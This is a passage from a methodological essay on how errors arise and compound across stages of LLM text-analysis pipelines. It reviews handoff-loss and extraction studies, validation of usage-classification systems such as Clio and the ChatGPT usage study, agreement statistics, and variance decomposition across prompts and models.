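The largest drop comes at the first handoff, where raw figures are used to calculate growth rates and ratios. Singh and Pawar conclude that each rewriting makes an error harder to recognise. That is plausible, but part of the decline is probably due to later stages leaving out some of the planted figures, which a detector then can't flag. The percentages still count those figures, because they are shares of all 346 that were planted. In a second experiment, which used a different model, 39% of the planted figures were missing from the final reports even though nothing had checked them. If a similar share disappeared in the first experiment,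 the judge may have recognised the remaining ones as easily as before.

Better judges helped but still missed errors. Singh and Pawar gave the researcher stage's output to four other models, which caught between 51.4% and 87.0% of the planted figures. The best caught 48 of the 49 altered percentages but missed 39 of the 270 altered dollar amounts. A cost figure that is 15% too high looks normal to a reader who doesn't have the filing. The same would be true of a complaint record that named the wrong product.

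### A check at the end and a check at every handoff

The second experiment ran three versions of the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash: one with no check, one with a check after the last stage, and one with a check after each of the first three stages, with corrections passed on to the next stage.

| | No check | Final check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
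| Planted figures replaced by the right value | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports with no planted figure left | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |

The final check barely helped because no later stage existed to correct the errors it recorded, and the report went out unchanged. The 2.3-point difference is presumably variation between runs. Singh and Pawar instead explain the result by saying that the pipeline has, by the end, destroyed the information needed to verify a claim. Their first experiment counts against this, since the matching script still flagged 67.1% of the planted figures in the reviewer's output. A company would get more out of a final check if it held back flagged reports or ran them again.

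The checks at the handoffs caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted figures. Singh and Pawar turn these into escape rates and multiply them:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The measured survival rate was 16.2%, and the paper attributes the gap to reformatted numbers that the script failed to match. Multiplying the rates also contributes to the gap, because each rate is a share of all 346 figures, not of those that the earlier checks missed. Together, the three checks caught 76.9%, hardly more than the first one alone, and missed 23.1%. This overlap is unsurprising because all three checks used the same script, and a number whose format the script fails to match in one check will probably be missed in the others.

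The survival rate is below 23.1%, because at most 56 of the 80 figures that escaped every check reached a final report. At least 24 dropped out along the way without being caught. Only 24.6% of the planted figures were still in the text by the third check, so the 10.7% for that check is not proof that prose is nearly impossible to check.

In 87 of 266 cases, the next stage caught the wrong figure and removed it but didn't insert the right one, which turns a measurement error into nonresponse. The checked reports also scored lower for quality, 3.93 out of 5 against 4.44 with the final check, because the evaluator couldn't see the filings and judged only whether each report was internally consistent.

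These checks had the right answers to compare against, which a company reading complaint letters doesn't have. To check the first handoff, the company would have to compare each record with the letter, probably using another model that makes mistakes of its own. The 16.2% therefore reflects favourable conditions.

Many pipelines check only that an output has the required format. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) shows that this check can miss the loss of evidence between stages. The experiment sent 60 cases based on US consumer finance complaints through decision, audit and escalation stages, with the evidence either intact or deliberately shortened, incomplete or contradictory. In all nine comparisons, worse evidence lowered the success rate, while the share of correctly formatted outputs was slightly higher. The audit stage detected the damage in every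 correctly formatted case, but the escalation stage recovered none of them. "Success" here depends on the model's own verdict, so the experiment provides little evidence about accuracy.

### Hiding the original problem from later stages

A handoff between stages can reduce accuracy even when nobody deliberately introduces an error. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this on mathematics problems, using 21 open-weight models. In its main pipeline, the first of four stages lists the quantities and the question, and the later stages set up and solve the calculation. Each later stage sees only the previous stage's output in the strict arm, but also sees the original problem in the full arm. Both arms use the same model, stages, instructions and output length limit, and the paper calls the difference in accuracy between them the decomposition tax.

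The largest loss was 40.5 percentage points, for Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. It solved 15.0% of the MATH-500 problems in the strict arm, 55.5% in the full arm, and 79.5% in a single call with no pipeline. The loss on MATH-500 was statistically distinguishable from zero for 17 of 20 models. Where a single call clearly beat the strict pipeline, showing the problem again recovered a median of 63% of the gap, so splitting up the task reduced accuracy even when every stage could see the original problem.

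Repeating the problem also makes the prompt longer, which alone might have improved accuracy. To test this, Bu and colleagues ran a placebo that kept the layout but replaced all the problem's words, or all but one, with blanks. Accuracy did not improve for any of the three models tested. They ran this control only on their other problem set, GSM-Hard, but it is good evidence that the later stages needed the problem's content.

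In a three-stage version, Bu and colleagues varied what the first stage had to pass on and whether it wrote a list or prose. A small change to one instruction made a large difference to the loss, which the table gives in percentage points for Gemma 3 12B.

| The first stage passes on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

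If a problem says that one tank holds twice as much as another, a list of quantities may keep the 2 but omit what it multiplies. Asking for "every relationship stated between them" reduced the loss caused by using lists for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. Complaint records can lose relationships in the same way. "Toaster, smoke, burned hand" doesn't show whether the toaster caused the burn or the customer had burned a hand earlier and mentioned it to explain a late reply.

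If only one stage can see the original problem again, it should be the stage after the handoff that loses information. Bu and colleagues tested this in a pipeline whose only lossy handoff was between the second and third stages. For Gemma 3 12B, showing the problem to the stage after that handoff raised the score by 23.5 points, compared with 25.0 points when every stage saw it. Showing it to the stage before the handoff lowered the score by 2.5 points. The later position gave better results for all seven models on both problem sets. Seeing the problem again may improve an earlier stage's output, but that output still has to pass through the lossy handoff.

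This is consistent with the snowball experiment, in which the earliest check caught the most, because Singh and Pawar planted their errors just before that check. A company that doesn't know where its pipeline loses information can't tell from either experiment where a check would work best.

Bu and colleagues tried to predict the weak handoff from the prompts alone. Their rule was that a stage told to output only an expression would suffer if the message it received contained too little information, while a stage allowed to reason step by step would compensate. They recorded their predictions before running two new pipelines, and the rule failed. In one pipeline, on all four models, the reasoning stage gained more from seeing the problem than the expression-only stage did (46.0 points against 9.0 for Gemma 3 12B). Of the four predictions meant to decide whether the rule held, three were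 wrong and the fourth could not be scored. A developer therefore has to find the weak handoff by experiment, showing the source to one stage at a time and scoring the results against gold labels.

The 40.5-point loss should not be assumed to apply to document analysis. Leaving out one quantity can make a mathematics problem unsolvable, whereas a complaint letter may mention a fire three times, so leaving out one mention need not lose the fact. On the one non-mathematical task that Bu and colleagues could measure cleanly, the loss was smaller than in mathematics in all four comparisons across two models. For one pipeline, it was 7.5 points, compared with 27.0 on MATH-500.

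### Newer models and summaries of summaries

The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model might write better handoffs. Bu and colleagues found only partial support for this. Gemma 4 12B, a newer version of the model that did worst in their experiments, solved 86.5% of the MATH-500 problems in one call but still lost 37.0 points in the strict arm.

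*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on small text games with hidden rules. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, which had learned about as much after eight rounds as the single agent had after four. The notes were long enough in principle, since the designers had fitted each game's full rules into 300 characters.

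Liu then changed one part of the chain at a time. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds, the loss disappeared, so changing agents did not itself cause it. When agents still received only 300 characters, but the writer of each note could reread the complete record, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Most of that loss therefore came from writing each summary from the previous one. A pipeline that reads letters in batches and updates a running summary after each batch does the same. If a fault shows up in only one letter per batch, the summary may omit it every time.

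Telling the writers to record evidence or keep a structured ledger made little difference in Liu's games, although one added phrase helped a great deal in the mathematics pipeline. This is probably because the mathematics stage received the whole problem and only needed instructions on what to keep, while Liu's writers worked from one round and an old note, before it was clear which details would matter.

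### Why two extraction studies disagree

Extracting data from scientific papers is much more like reading complaint letters. Two comparisons of staged and direct methods for this task gave opposite results.

Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, tried to recreate a hand-built dataset on intercropping, the practice of growing two crops together. They had six open-weight models extract up to 42 fields per experiment from 90 papers, and tested each model in three setups: one direct call, a two-step workflow, and a team of agents. The direct call scored best for all six models, although its highest average was only 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises wrong, unsupported and missing values.

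Some of the direct call's advantage came from empty results. With one model, the agent team returned an empty table for 34 of the 90 papers, while the direct call never did. On papers for which all three methods returned a non-empty table, the direct call still did better with four of the six models.

*Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* (Wang, Raj and colleagues, 2025) tested the extraction of 47 features of 396 alloys from 100 papers using OpenAI's o3-mini, and found that the staged method performed better. The staged pipeline first lists the materials, then extracts each one's microstructure and properties, and then checks everything. In the version with source tracking, the model also records the passage that supports each value and passes it on to later stages.

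| | One call | Staged | Staged with source tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.914 | 0.972 | 0.978 |
| Recall | 0.828 | 0.814 | 0.940 |
| Materials missed, out of 396 | 37 | 43 | 13 |

Splitting the work into stages slightly lowered overall recall until Wang and colleagues added source tracking. Precision did not improve for every type of property. In the results table, average precision for properties such as hardness and strength fell from 0.978 with one call to 0.941 with source tracking, while recall rose from 0.896 to 0.991. The paper's text describes this as a decrease in precision but gives the two figures in reverse order. Its claim of "zero false positives" means that the pipeline invented no materials. The pipeline still produced wrong values, often by assigning one material's property to another.

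Differences in access to the source explain part of the disagreement. In the intercropping workflow, the first step kept only the passages it tagged as relevant, so the second step could not recover anything the first had missed. In the materials pipeline, every stage received the full article. The mathematics results are consistent with this explanation.

But the staged materials pipeline without source tracking missed more materials than the single call, even though it also had the full article. According to Wang and colleagues, references such as "the FSA specimen" had lost their meaning by the final check, which then merged or removed real materials. A final check that can change the output can therefore also introduce errors. The intercropping agents also kept the original paper, but they worked from a first draft and sometimes carried its mistakes forward. For one paper with two true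 records, they produced 15.

The important factor seems to be whether a later stage can connect each value to the passage it came from. The two studies can't establish this by themselves, because they also differ in models, subject and how they divide the work. For example, the materials pipeline handled one alloy at a time, which may have helped regardless of source tracking. The experts who prepared its gold labels also reviewed disagreements with a model's output, which could favour whichever pipeline produced that output.

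*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studies chains in which every stage can see the original question. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor works on it, and a critic reviews it. The paper measures how often a later stage corrects a wrong answer (repair) or spoils a right one (harm). Claude Sonnet 4 did well as an executor, with a repair rate of 10.0% and a harm rate of 0.25%. As a critic, its rates were 3.0% and 1.9%, so the harm offset much of the repair.

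Barrak also reports that a structured handoff raised accuracy by up to 36.2 points on programming questions, but by almost nothing on logic questions. The handoff probably explains little of the 36.2-point gain, which occurred in a chain made up entirely of Claude Sonnet 4. That model scored 53.5% on the programming questions in a single call, but as the planner in the structured pipelines it was already right 96% of the time before any handoff. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained at most 1.1 points from working in a structured chain of three instead of alone.

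### From lost items to a wrong total

Nearly all of these results are counts of individual mistakes, which can rank pipelines differently than the error in a total would. In the materials study, the single call missed 37 alloys and invented 12, so it made 49 mistakes, but its total was only 25 too low. The staged pipeline without source tracking missed 43 alloys. If it invented none, it made fewer mistakes than the single call, but its total was 43 too low.

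Planted errors are an especially poor guide to the error in a total because the experimenter chooses their direction. Singh and Pawar moved each figure up or down at random. If 210 dollar figures of equal size, about as many as survived without checks, were each wrong by 15% to 40% in a random direction, their sum would typically be off by only about 2%, compared with more than 25% if all the errors were upward.

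Information lost at a handoff is more likely to push a total in one direction. If a record omits the scorched worktop, a hazard is counted as a no, and the omission creates no false alarm elsewhere to offset it. The loss can also depend only on where a fact appears in a document. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes software that shortens a text by cutting off its end. If customers tend to describe the product first and the injury last, such a cut would remove injuries far more often than product names. A handoff can also keep a topic but weaken the finding. In the experiments of *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), this happened to safety problems that one agent had correctly identified and passed to the next. Similarly, "burned her hand" could reach the classifier as "concerned about heat".

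Experiments that plant errors also can't measure how often a pipeline loses information in ordinary use. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) counted unplanted losses in a test of AI agents that build software. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the coordinating agent had a required detail but failed to pass it to the agent doing the work. This rate is a lower bound, because the benchmark counts details that arrived too late as a different kind of failure. The rate for document pipelines could be quite different.

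Lu and colleagues followed extraction errors through to a statistical result. In the hand-built data, crop pairs used land more efficiently when their growing seasons overlapped less, with a slope of 0.290 and a 95% interval from 0.166 to 0.413. The data from direct extraction gave a positive slope with all six models, and five of the slopes were statistically significant, but most were too large. The slope closest to the hand-built result, 0.295, had a confidence interval that included zero, so a researcher without the hand-built data would have had little reason to prefer it.

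## Tests of deployed systems against known answers

Lu and colleagues could tell that most of their slopes were too large because a hand-built dataset already existed. AI companies that study how people use their chatbots have no such dataset. Users send far more messages than staff could read, and privacy rules restrict who may look at them. The companies therefore analyse conversations with pipelines, which they test on smaller sets of conversations whose correct labels they know.

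### How Clio worked

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a detailed test of this kind in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that reports what people use Claude for. Its models are now long out of date, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but later systems face the same problems of testing. Clio had five stages:

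1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, read each conversation and summarised what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. An embedding model turned each summary into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorted the summaries into clusters, sometimes thousands of them.
3. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read a sample of summaries from each cluster and wrote a title and description.
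4. Claude and k-means grouped the clusters into broader ones, which produced a hierarchy.
5. Analysts browsed the titles and counts on a map or a tree, without seeing the conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations. In a sample of one million conversations from October 2024, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10%.

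To protect privacy, Clio discarded any cluster that came from too few accounts or conversations. In survey terms, this is deliberate nonresponse that affects only unusual topics. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding rare behaviours, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

### What reviewers found at each stage

The team could check real conversations because a small number of Anthropic employees are allowed to read them for limited purposes. Half of the material came from ordinary conversations and half from ones that Anthropic's safety software had flagged as potentially harmful.

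| What reviewers judged | Ordinary | Flagged | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the summary reflect the conversation? (200 conversations) | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| Does the cluster's title fit its contents? (183 clusters) | 99% | 96% | 97% |
| Does the broader cluster's title fit its contents? (183 clusters) | 95% | 99% | 97% |

The summaries went wrong mainly in long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some of the user's requests. It typically kept any harmful requests, which may be why it did better on flagged conversations.

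Multiplying the combined figures gives 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 90%. That number describes an even mix of ordinary and flagged conversations, but Claude's actual usage has a different mix. The separate columns are more informative, though their samples are small. With 100 ordinary conversations, a result of 93% is compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 97%.

### Almost 39,000 invented conversations

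Tamkin and colleagues also tested the whole chain on conversations that Claude had written about known topics. They chose 20 broad categories by hand, such as financial planning. Claude divided each category into narrower topics and wrote several opening messages on each, varying the length, tone and language. It then continued each conversation as if answering a real user. This produced 19,476 ordinary conversations in 15 languages. A second set of 19,488 covered 18 concerning categories, such as questions about making illegal drugs.

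Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without access to their true categories. The team then gave it the list of those categories, and Clio assigned each cluster to the best match. It placed 94% of the ordinary conversations and 84% of the concerning ones in the right category. Accuracy on the ordinary conversations ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

The 94% is close to the 90% from multiplication only when the two kinds of material are combined. The second row of the table gives a range from the union bound's worst case to the accuracy of the weakest stage, which the whole chain can't exceed.

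| | Ordinary | Concerning |
|---|---|---|
| Stage figures multiplied | 87% | 93% |
| Possible range, whatever the overlap | 87–93% | 93–96% |
| End-to-end test | 94% | 84% |

The stage reviews suggest that Clio did better on concerning conversations than on ordinary ones, but the end-to-end test suggests the opposite. Both end-to-end results fall outside the possible range. Small samples could explain the one-point gap for ordinary conversations but probably not the nine-point gap for concerning ones, so the two kinds of test must have measured different things.

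The two 97% figures are shares of cluster titles rather than conversations, so a misleading title on a huge cluster counts the same as one on a tiny cluster. For the first clustering stage, Tamkin and colleagues also report that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. They give no such figure for the broader clusters.

The tests also differ in what counts as correct. A reviewer could reject a summary that left out one of three requests, but the end-to-end test measured only whether the conversation was put in the right one of 20 categories, and a poor summary is often good enough for that. The texts differed as well. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the low score on concerning material partly to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both its work inside Clio and the quality of the test conversations it wrote. Some categories also overlapped, such as conspiracy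 theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

Even perfectly comparable stage reviews don't follow the same conversation from one stage to the next, so they can't show whether the conversations with bad summaries are also the ones in the wrong clusters. They can also miss an error that later stages preserve. If Clio summarises a question about a stock as a business case study, the summary fits in a cluster of business case studies, and a reviewer who compares summaries with cluster titles will approve it. The end-to-end test counts such errors however they arose, because it compares the final result with a right answer attached to the conversation before the first stage. But it doesn't show which stage caused them, so the team could only suggest reasons for the 84%.

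### From 94% accuracy to a share

The 94% doesn't apply directly to published results such as the share for app development, because the team supplied the top-level categories in the test, while Clio created its own for the million real conversations. When Clio also created the categories for the synthetic data, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Tamkin and colleagues call that technically correct, but a reader couldn't work out the share of political questions from that category.

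A test can also make the totals look more accurate than they would be in real traffic if its categories are about equally common. Suppose each of 20 categories makes up 5% of the test set, and 6% of conversations go to a wrong category at random. Every category then gains as many conversations as it loses, so all 20 shares come out right. In real traffic, where categories differ widely in size, the same error rate would inflate the small ones, just as false alarms inflated the count of hazard letters. A true share of 0.5% would become about 0.8%, while a share of 30% would fall only to 28.4%.

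Clio's privacy check has a similar problem with small numbers. An auditor model found private information in about 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions that analysts see. The auditor was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, and an error rate of 2% would exceed the 1.5% it was measuring. However, the team had made the test examples deliberately hard, so the auditor probably erred less often on ordinary summaries.

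For a later analysis of 4,459,238 Claude conversations, published in 2025, Anthropic ran two validation pilots on WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats that people had with older OpenAI models through a free website. Staff labelled some of the chats by hand and revised their definitions and prompts until Claude's labels matched theirs more than 80% of the time. That threshold is a weak test for rare categories. If 3% of conversations belong to a category, a classifier that always answers no will match a careful reader's labels 97% of the time. Revising a prompt until it passes can also inflate the final score, unless the last test uses conversations that weren't used for the revisions.

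### The ChatGPT study and its 149 test conversations

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used an automated pipeline to classify users' messages to ChatGPT. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute quotes them as saying that no researcher saw the messages' content. The sample was 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary, but 1.5 million conversations according to OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*. OpenAI probably counted each message as a conversation.

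David Deming, a co-author of the study, explains in his newsletter Forklightning that GPT-5 classified each message individually and could use the previous ten as context. The team chose this partly because some people keep one ongoing conversation that jumps between topics. The reported 73% for non-work use is therefore a share of messages, so someone who sends 50 short messages about a holiday counts for more than someone who sends one long request about a contract.

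Deming also says that the team compared each classification prompt with human judgments on WildChat. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post critical of the method, puts the test set at 149 conversations and reports how well the human raters agreed with each other. It uses kappa, a common measure of agreement that allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

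A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The raters reached 0.46 on the topic of a conversation and only 0.13 on the quality of the interaction, so for quality there is hardly a right answer for the model to match. Raters agreed more on topic, but a test can't establish a classifier's accuracy much more precisely than people agree on the answers.

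The size of the test set matters most for small categories. Deming reports that relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and uses this figure to reject a claim that therapy and companionship are the main use of generative AI. If the category were equally common in WildChat, a test set of 149 conversations would include about three examples. Even if the classifier made no false alarms on the other 146, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%, by the usual rule that the true rate can be as high as about 3/*n* when there are zero errors in *n* cases. False alarms at that rate would account for the entire 1.9%. Deming's conclusion still holds, because false alarms would make the true share smaller, and the classifier would have to miss most such messages for the category to rival the leading ones. But the test is far too small to distinguish a share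 of 1% from one of 3%.

The blog post also suggests, less convincingly, that classification bias may explain the growth of non-work use from 53% to more than 70% of messages. As the theory section showed, if the classifier's error rates stayed the same, the reported growth would be smaller than the true growth. Errors could have created the trend only if they became more frequent or changed direction, for example because people began to send different kinds of messages.

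The blogger's point about definitions is stronger. The prompt asks whether the last user message is likely to be part of some work. In the blogger's trial, a work conversation that ended with a casual remark was classified as non-work. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the analyst means by work use, so it is a specification error, and human raters who follow the same instruction would reproduce it.

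### A good agreement score with a wrong total

Kappa, like an accuracy score, doesn't measure whether false alarms and misses cancel out. Suppose readers find 100 hazards in a sample of 1,000 complaint letters, and the company tries two classifiers on those letters.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found, out of 100 | 50 | 100 |
| False alarms | 50 | 100 |
| Letters marked yes | 100 | 200 |
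| Agreement with the readers | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.62 |

Classifier B has the higher kappa but reports twice the true number of hazards. Classifier A gets the total exactly right, though half of the letters it marks as reporting a hazard do not report one. A company that wants to find dangerous products should prefer B, but one that only wants to know the share of letters reporting hazards should prefer A, despite its lower kappa.

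Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, found a large error of this kind. They studied 500 conversations between university students and AI tools and measured, among other things, whether each conversation depended on an assignment, as when a student pastes in a homework question. For one tool, which let medical science students practise on past exam questions, the model flagged 72% of conversations and human raters only 7%. Practice questions look much like homework, and the model apparently failed to distinguish them. The paper's results table also gives 72% as the model's average score, so the figure may be an average probability and not a share of conversations. Either way, the model overestimated how much conversations depended on assignments. On a five-point scale, its ratings across all the tools averaged 3.00, compared with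 1.49 for the human ratings.

GPT-5's ratings correlated with the human ones at only 0.31, which was a warning sign. A simpler detector, which looked for signs such as numbered questions, had a misleadingly high score. It matched the human rating exactly in 82% of conversations, while the two human raters matched each other in only 75%. The human raters gave the lowest rating, meaning no dependency, to 81% of conversations, so a program that always returned that rating would have scored almost as well without detecting any cases.

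Correlations don't reveal constant errors, since ratings that are all one point too high still correlate perfectly with the truth. Tamkin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84 between Claude's and human ratings of how harmful a conversation was. They used the ratings mainly to compare clusters, which a constant error would not affect. The same ratings would be a poor basis for reporting what share of conversations were harmful.

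### A category more than twice its true size

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, which shares its title with OpenAI's study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations by paying 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to upload their complete ChatGPT histories. To keep their results comparable, they reused classifiers from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of OpenAI's sorts conversations into asking (seeking information or advice), doing (requesting a piece of work) and expressing (mainly sharing something, such as a feeling).

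The study checked its classifiers against 194 hand-labelled conversations. For the "expressing" category, recall was 0.78 and precision 0.35, so the classifier found most of the real cases, but almost two thirds of the conversations it marked belonged elsewhere. Its count was therefore about 2.2 times the true count (0.78/0.35). One of the study's main findings is that "expressing" grew from a few percent of conversations to roughly a fifth or more in every country. If the two rates hold for the whole collection, a reported share of 20% corresponds to a true share of about 9%.

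The reported growth is harder to judge. With a reported share of 20%, these rates imply that the classifier wrongly marks about 14% of all other conversations. At that rate, it would have reported at least 14% in the early months even if nobody had expressed anything, but it reported only a few percent. So either the false-alarm rate rose over time, or the 194 conversations don't represent the recent ones. If the false-alarm rate rose, part of the reported growth comes from classifier errors. Hand labels from several periods would settle this, unlike a single pooled test.

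Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also looked for topics in each country separately, without a fixed list of categories. They found health questions in India and Brazil, Urdu–English translation in Pakistan, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's categories merge these uses into broader ones such as "practical guidance". A classifier could assign every conversation to the right broad category and still hide these uses, and a test that takes its known answers from the same list of categories can't detect this.

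### Reading everything the model flagged

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A Gemini model scored each message from 0 to 10 on 28 features, such as a user expressing delusional beliefs. For each feature, the team checked by hand ten messages the model had flagged and ten random ones, 560 in total. Agreement (kappa) between the model and the human majority was 0.566, close to the 0.613 among the human raters.

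For the two most sensitive features, two team members read every flagged message. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts (85.2%) and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts (61.7%). The model therefore flagged 62% more messages for violent thoughts than the reviewers confirmed. The moderate overall kappa did not show how much the two confirmation rates differed. Moore and colleagues used only the confirmed messages in their analysis.

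This removes the false alarms but not the misses. The team had set a high cut-off, a score of 9, for harm-related features to avoid false alarms, and a high cut-off usually increases misses. If about half of the messages came from users, missing one violent message in roughly every 2,400 user messages would make the true number twice as high as 82. Checking ten random messages per feature can't detect a rate that low, so 82 is best read as a minimum.

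The design of the 560-message sample also limits its use for estimating totals. The model had flagged half of the messages, but most features are much rarer than that in the logs, so the overall accuracy of 77.9% doesn't apply to the logs as a whole. An analyst would have to weight the flagged and random messages by how common each kind is in the logs. Moore and colleagues recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about proportions from LLM annotators and suggest manual review and open methods as the remedy.

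### Test conversations and real ones

All these tests rely on a pipeline making the same errors on the test material as on the material it was built for. Synthetic conversations make this less likely because they are usually cleaner than real ones. Claude wrote each of Clio's test conversations around a single topic, while Clio's summaries of real conversations failed mostly when the user raised several. Real users also use sarcasm and slang and refer to recent news, which Tamkin and colleagues list as possible sources of error. Claude models also both wrote and classified the test conversations. A model may interpret its own phrasing more easily than that of real users, and if it misunderstands a category, it may write examples that fit the misunderstanding.

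Public datasets contain real conversations, but from different people than those who use the deployed system. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on two public datasets, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and found a different mix of uses from Claude's. WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what models can do or will refuse. Precision depends on how common a category is, so precision measured on WildChat doesn't apply to traffic with a different mix. Sensitivity and specificity would still apply if the conversations within each category were alike, but people on a public research site may raise personal matters less often, or in different words, than they do in private. Donated histories such as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's are closer to ordinary use, though theirs come only from people who do paid online tasks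 and agreed to share.

The Clio evaluation used real conversations to review individual stages, but checked the final output against known answers only on synthetic data. Doing the same check on real conversations would have taken little extra work. The staff who read 100 ordinary conversations to check the summaries could also have noted each conversation's broad category and compared their notes with Clio's final assignments.

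The manufacturer with 100,000 complaint letters can run that test on several hundred of its own letters, if its staff are allowed to read them, and then use the labels to correct the total. Synthetic letters would still help with rare hazards. If one letter in 10,000 describes a battery fire, a random sample of 500 will probably contain none, but 200 invented letters about battery fires would show whether the extraction stage tends to omit the fire. The stage would probably score better on invented letters than on real ones, because customers describe fires less clearly than a model does, so a poor score would be more informative than a good one.

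## Running the same analysis again with different models and prompts

A company that has no labelled letters can still run its pipeline several times and compare the shares it gets. Repeating the run with nothing changed shows only how much the model's randomness affects the result. If the company changes the model or rewords the prompt, it can see how far the result depends on choices that an analyst could reasonably have made differently. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, call stability across identical runs replicability and stability across changes in model or prompt robustness.

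A replicable result can still be poor. In one test, three runs of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, classified political advertisements with F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one score between 0 and 1. The model did about equally badly each time, and without labels the reruns would have shown only that it was consistent.

### What can shift an answer

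Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, sort the causes of unstable answers into five groups.

| Source | What can vary | In the complaint-letter pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | How the analyst defines the concept | "Hazard" may or may not include near misses |
| Interface and context | Wording, layout, order of options, role given to the model | One prompt lists "yes" first, another lists "no" first |
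| Model preferences | The habits of a particular model | One model rarely counts a smell of burning as a hazard |
| Output extraction | How software turns the reply into a label | A script searches for "no" and finds it in "not sure, probably yes" |
| System and aggregation | Model updates, hardware, how votes are combined | The provider updates the model halfway through the archive |

In one experiment, models repeatedly chose between the same two business plans, and changing the prompt reportedly shifted their choices by 12 to 85 percentage points. Telling the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of the company's founder produced the 85-point shift. Asking which plan was better written instead of which was more likely to succeed produced a shift of 12 to 13 points, but these are different questions, and a careful human might also answer them differently. Rewordings that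 keep the meaning are a fairer test. Restructuring the sentence shifted the answers by 8 to 28 points compared with other phrasings, while replacing words with synonyms made no clear difference. The choice of model mattered more than these rewordings. Five of six models preferred plan A in at least 75% of runs, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in only 15%.

These results concern one pair of plans, so they don't show how much a share based on 100,000 letters would change. A new prompt might change as many answers from no to yes as from yes to no, leaving the share the same. It might also produce more yes answers overall. An analyst therefore needs to separate the changes that average out over many documents from those that don't.

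### Splitting the variance by source

Messing's total evaluation error does this with generalizability theory, a method that psychologists developed to work out how much a test score depends on the questions and the examiner. It represents each answer as a sum:

answer = overall average + document + prompt + model + (document × prompt) + (document × model) + (prompt × model) + remainder

Each term after the first is a deviation that averages zero. The model term is positive for a model that labels letters "yes" more often than average. The document × model term is positive when a model is more likely to label a particular letter "yes" than its overall rate of yes labels and the letter's content would suggest. Statisticians call this a mixed model because it treats some factors as fixed and others as random draws from a larger set. Messing calls the labelling model a judge and also varies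 the temperature, which is left out here for simplicity.

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a pilot sample of documents, and several prompts and models that would all be defensible choices.
2. Run every combination of document, prompt and model, preferably more than once.
3. Fit the mixed model, which estimates a variance for each term.
4. Use these variances to project the error of designs that nobody has run yet, and choose one that fits the budget.

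For the projection, let *N* be the number of documents, *V* the number of prompts, *M* the number of models and *R* the number of repeated runs. If the final figure is an average over all of them, its variance is the sum of the variances in the first column below, each divided by the number beside it in the second column.

| Variance of | Divided by | Shrinks with more documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Document | *N* | Yes |
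| Prompt | *V* | No |
| Model | *M* | No |
| Document × prompt | *N* × *V* | Yes |
| Document × model | *N* × *M* | Yes |
| Prompt × model | *V* × *M* | No |
| Remainder | *N* × *V* × *M* × *R* | Yes |

If a pipeline uses only one prompt and one model, processing more documents does not reduce the variance from the choice of prompt and model, just as surveying more people with the same interviewer does not remove that interviewer's bias.

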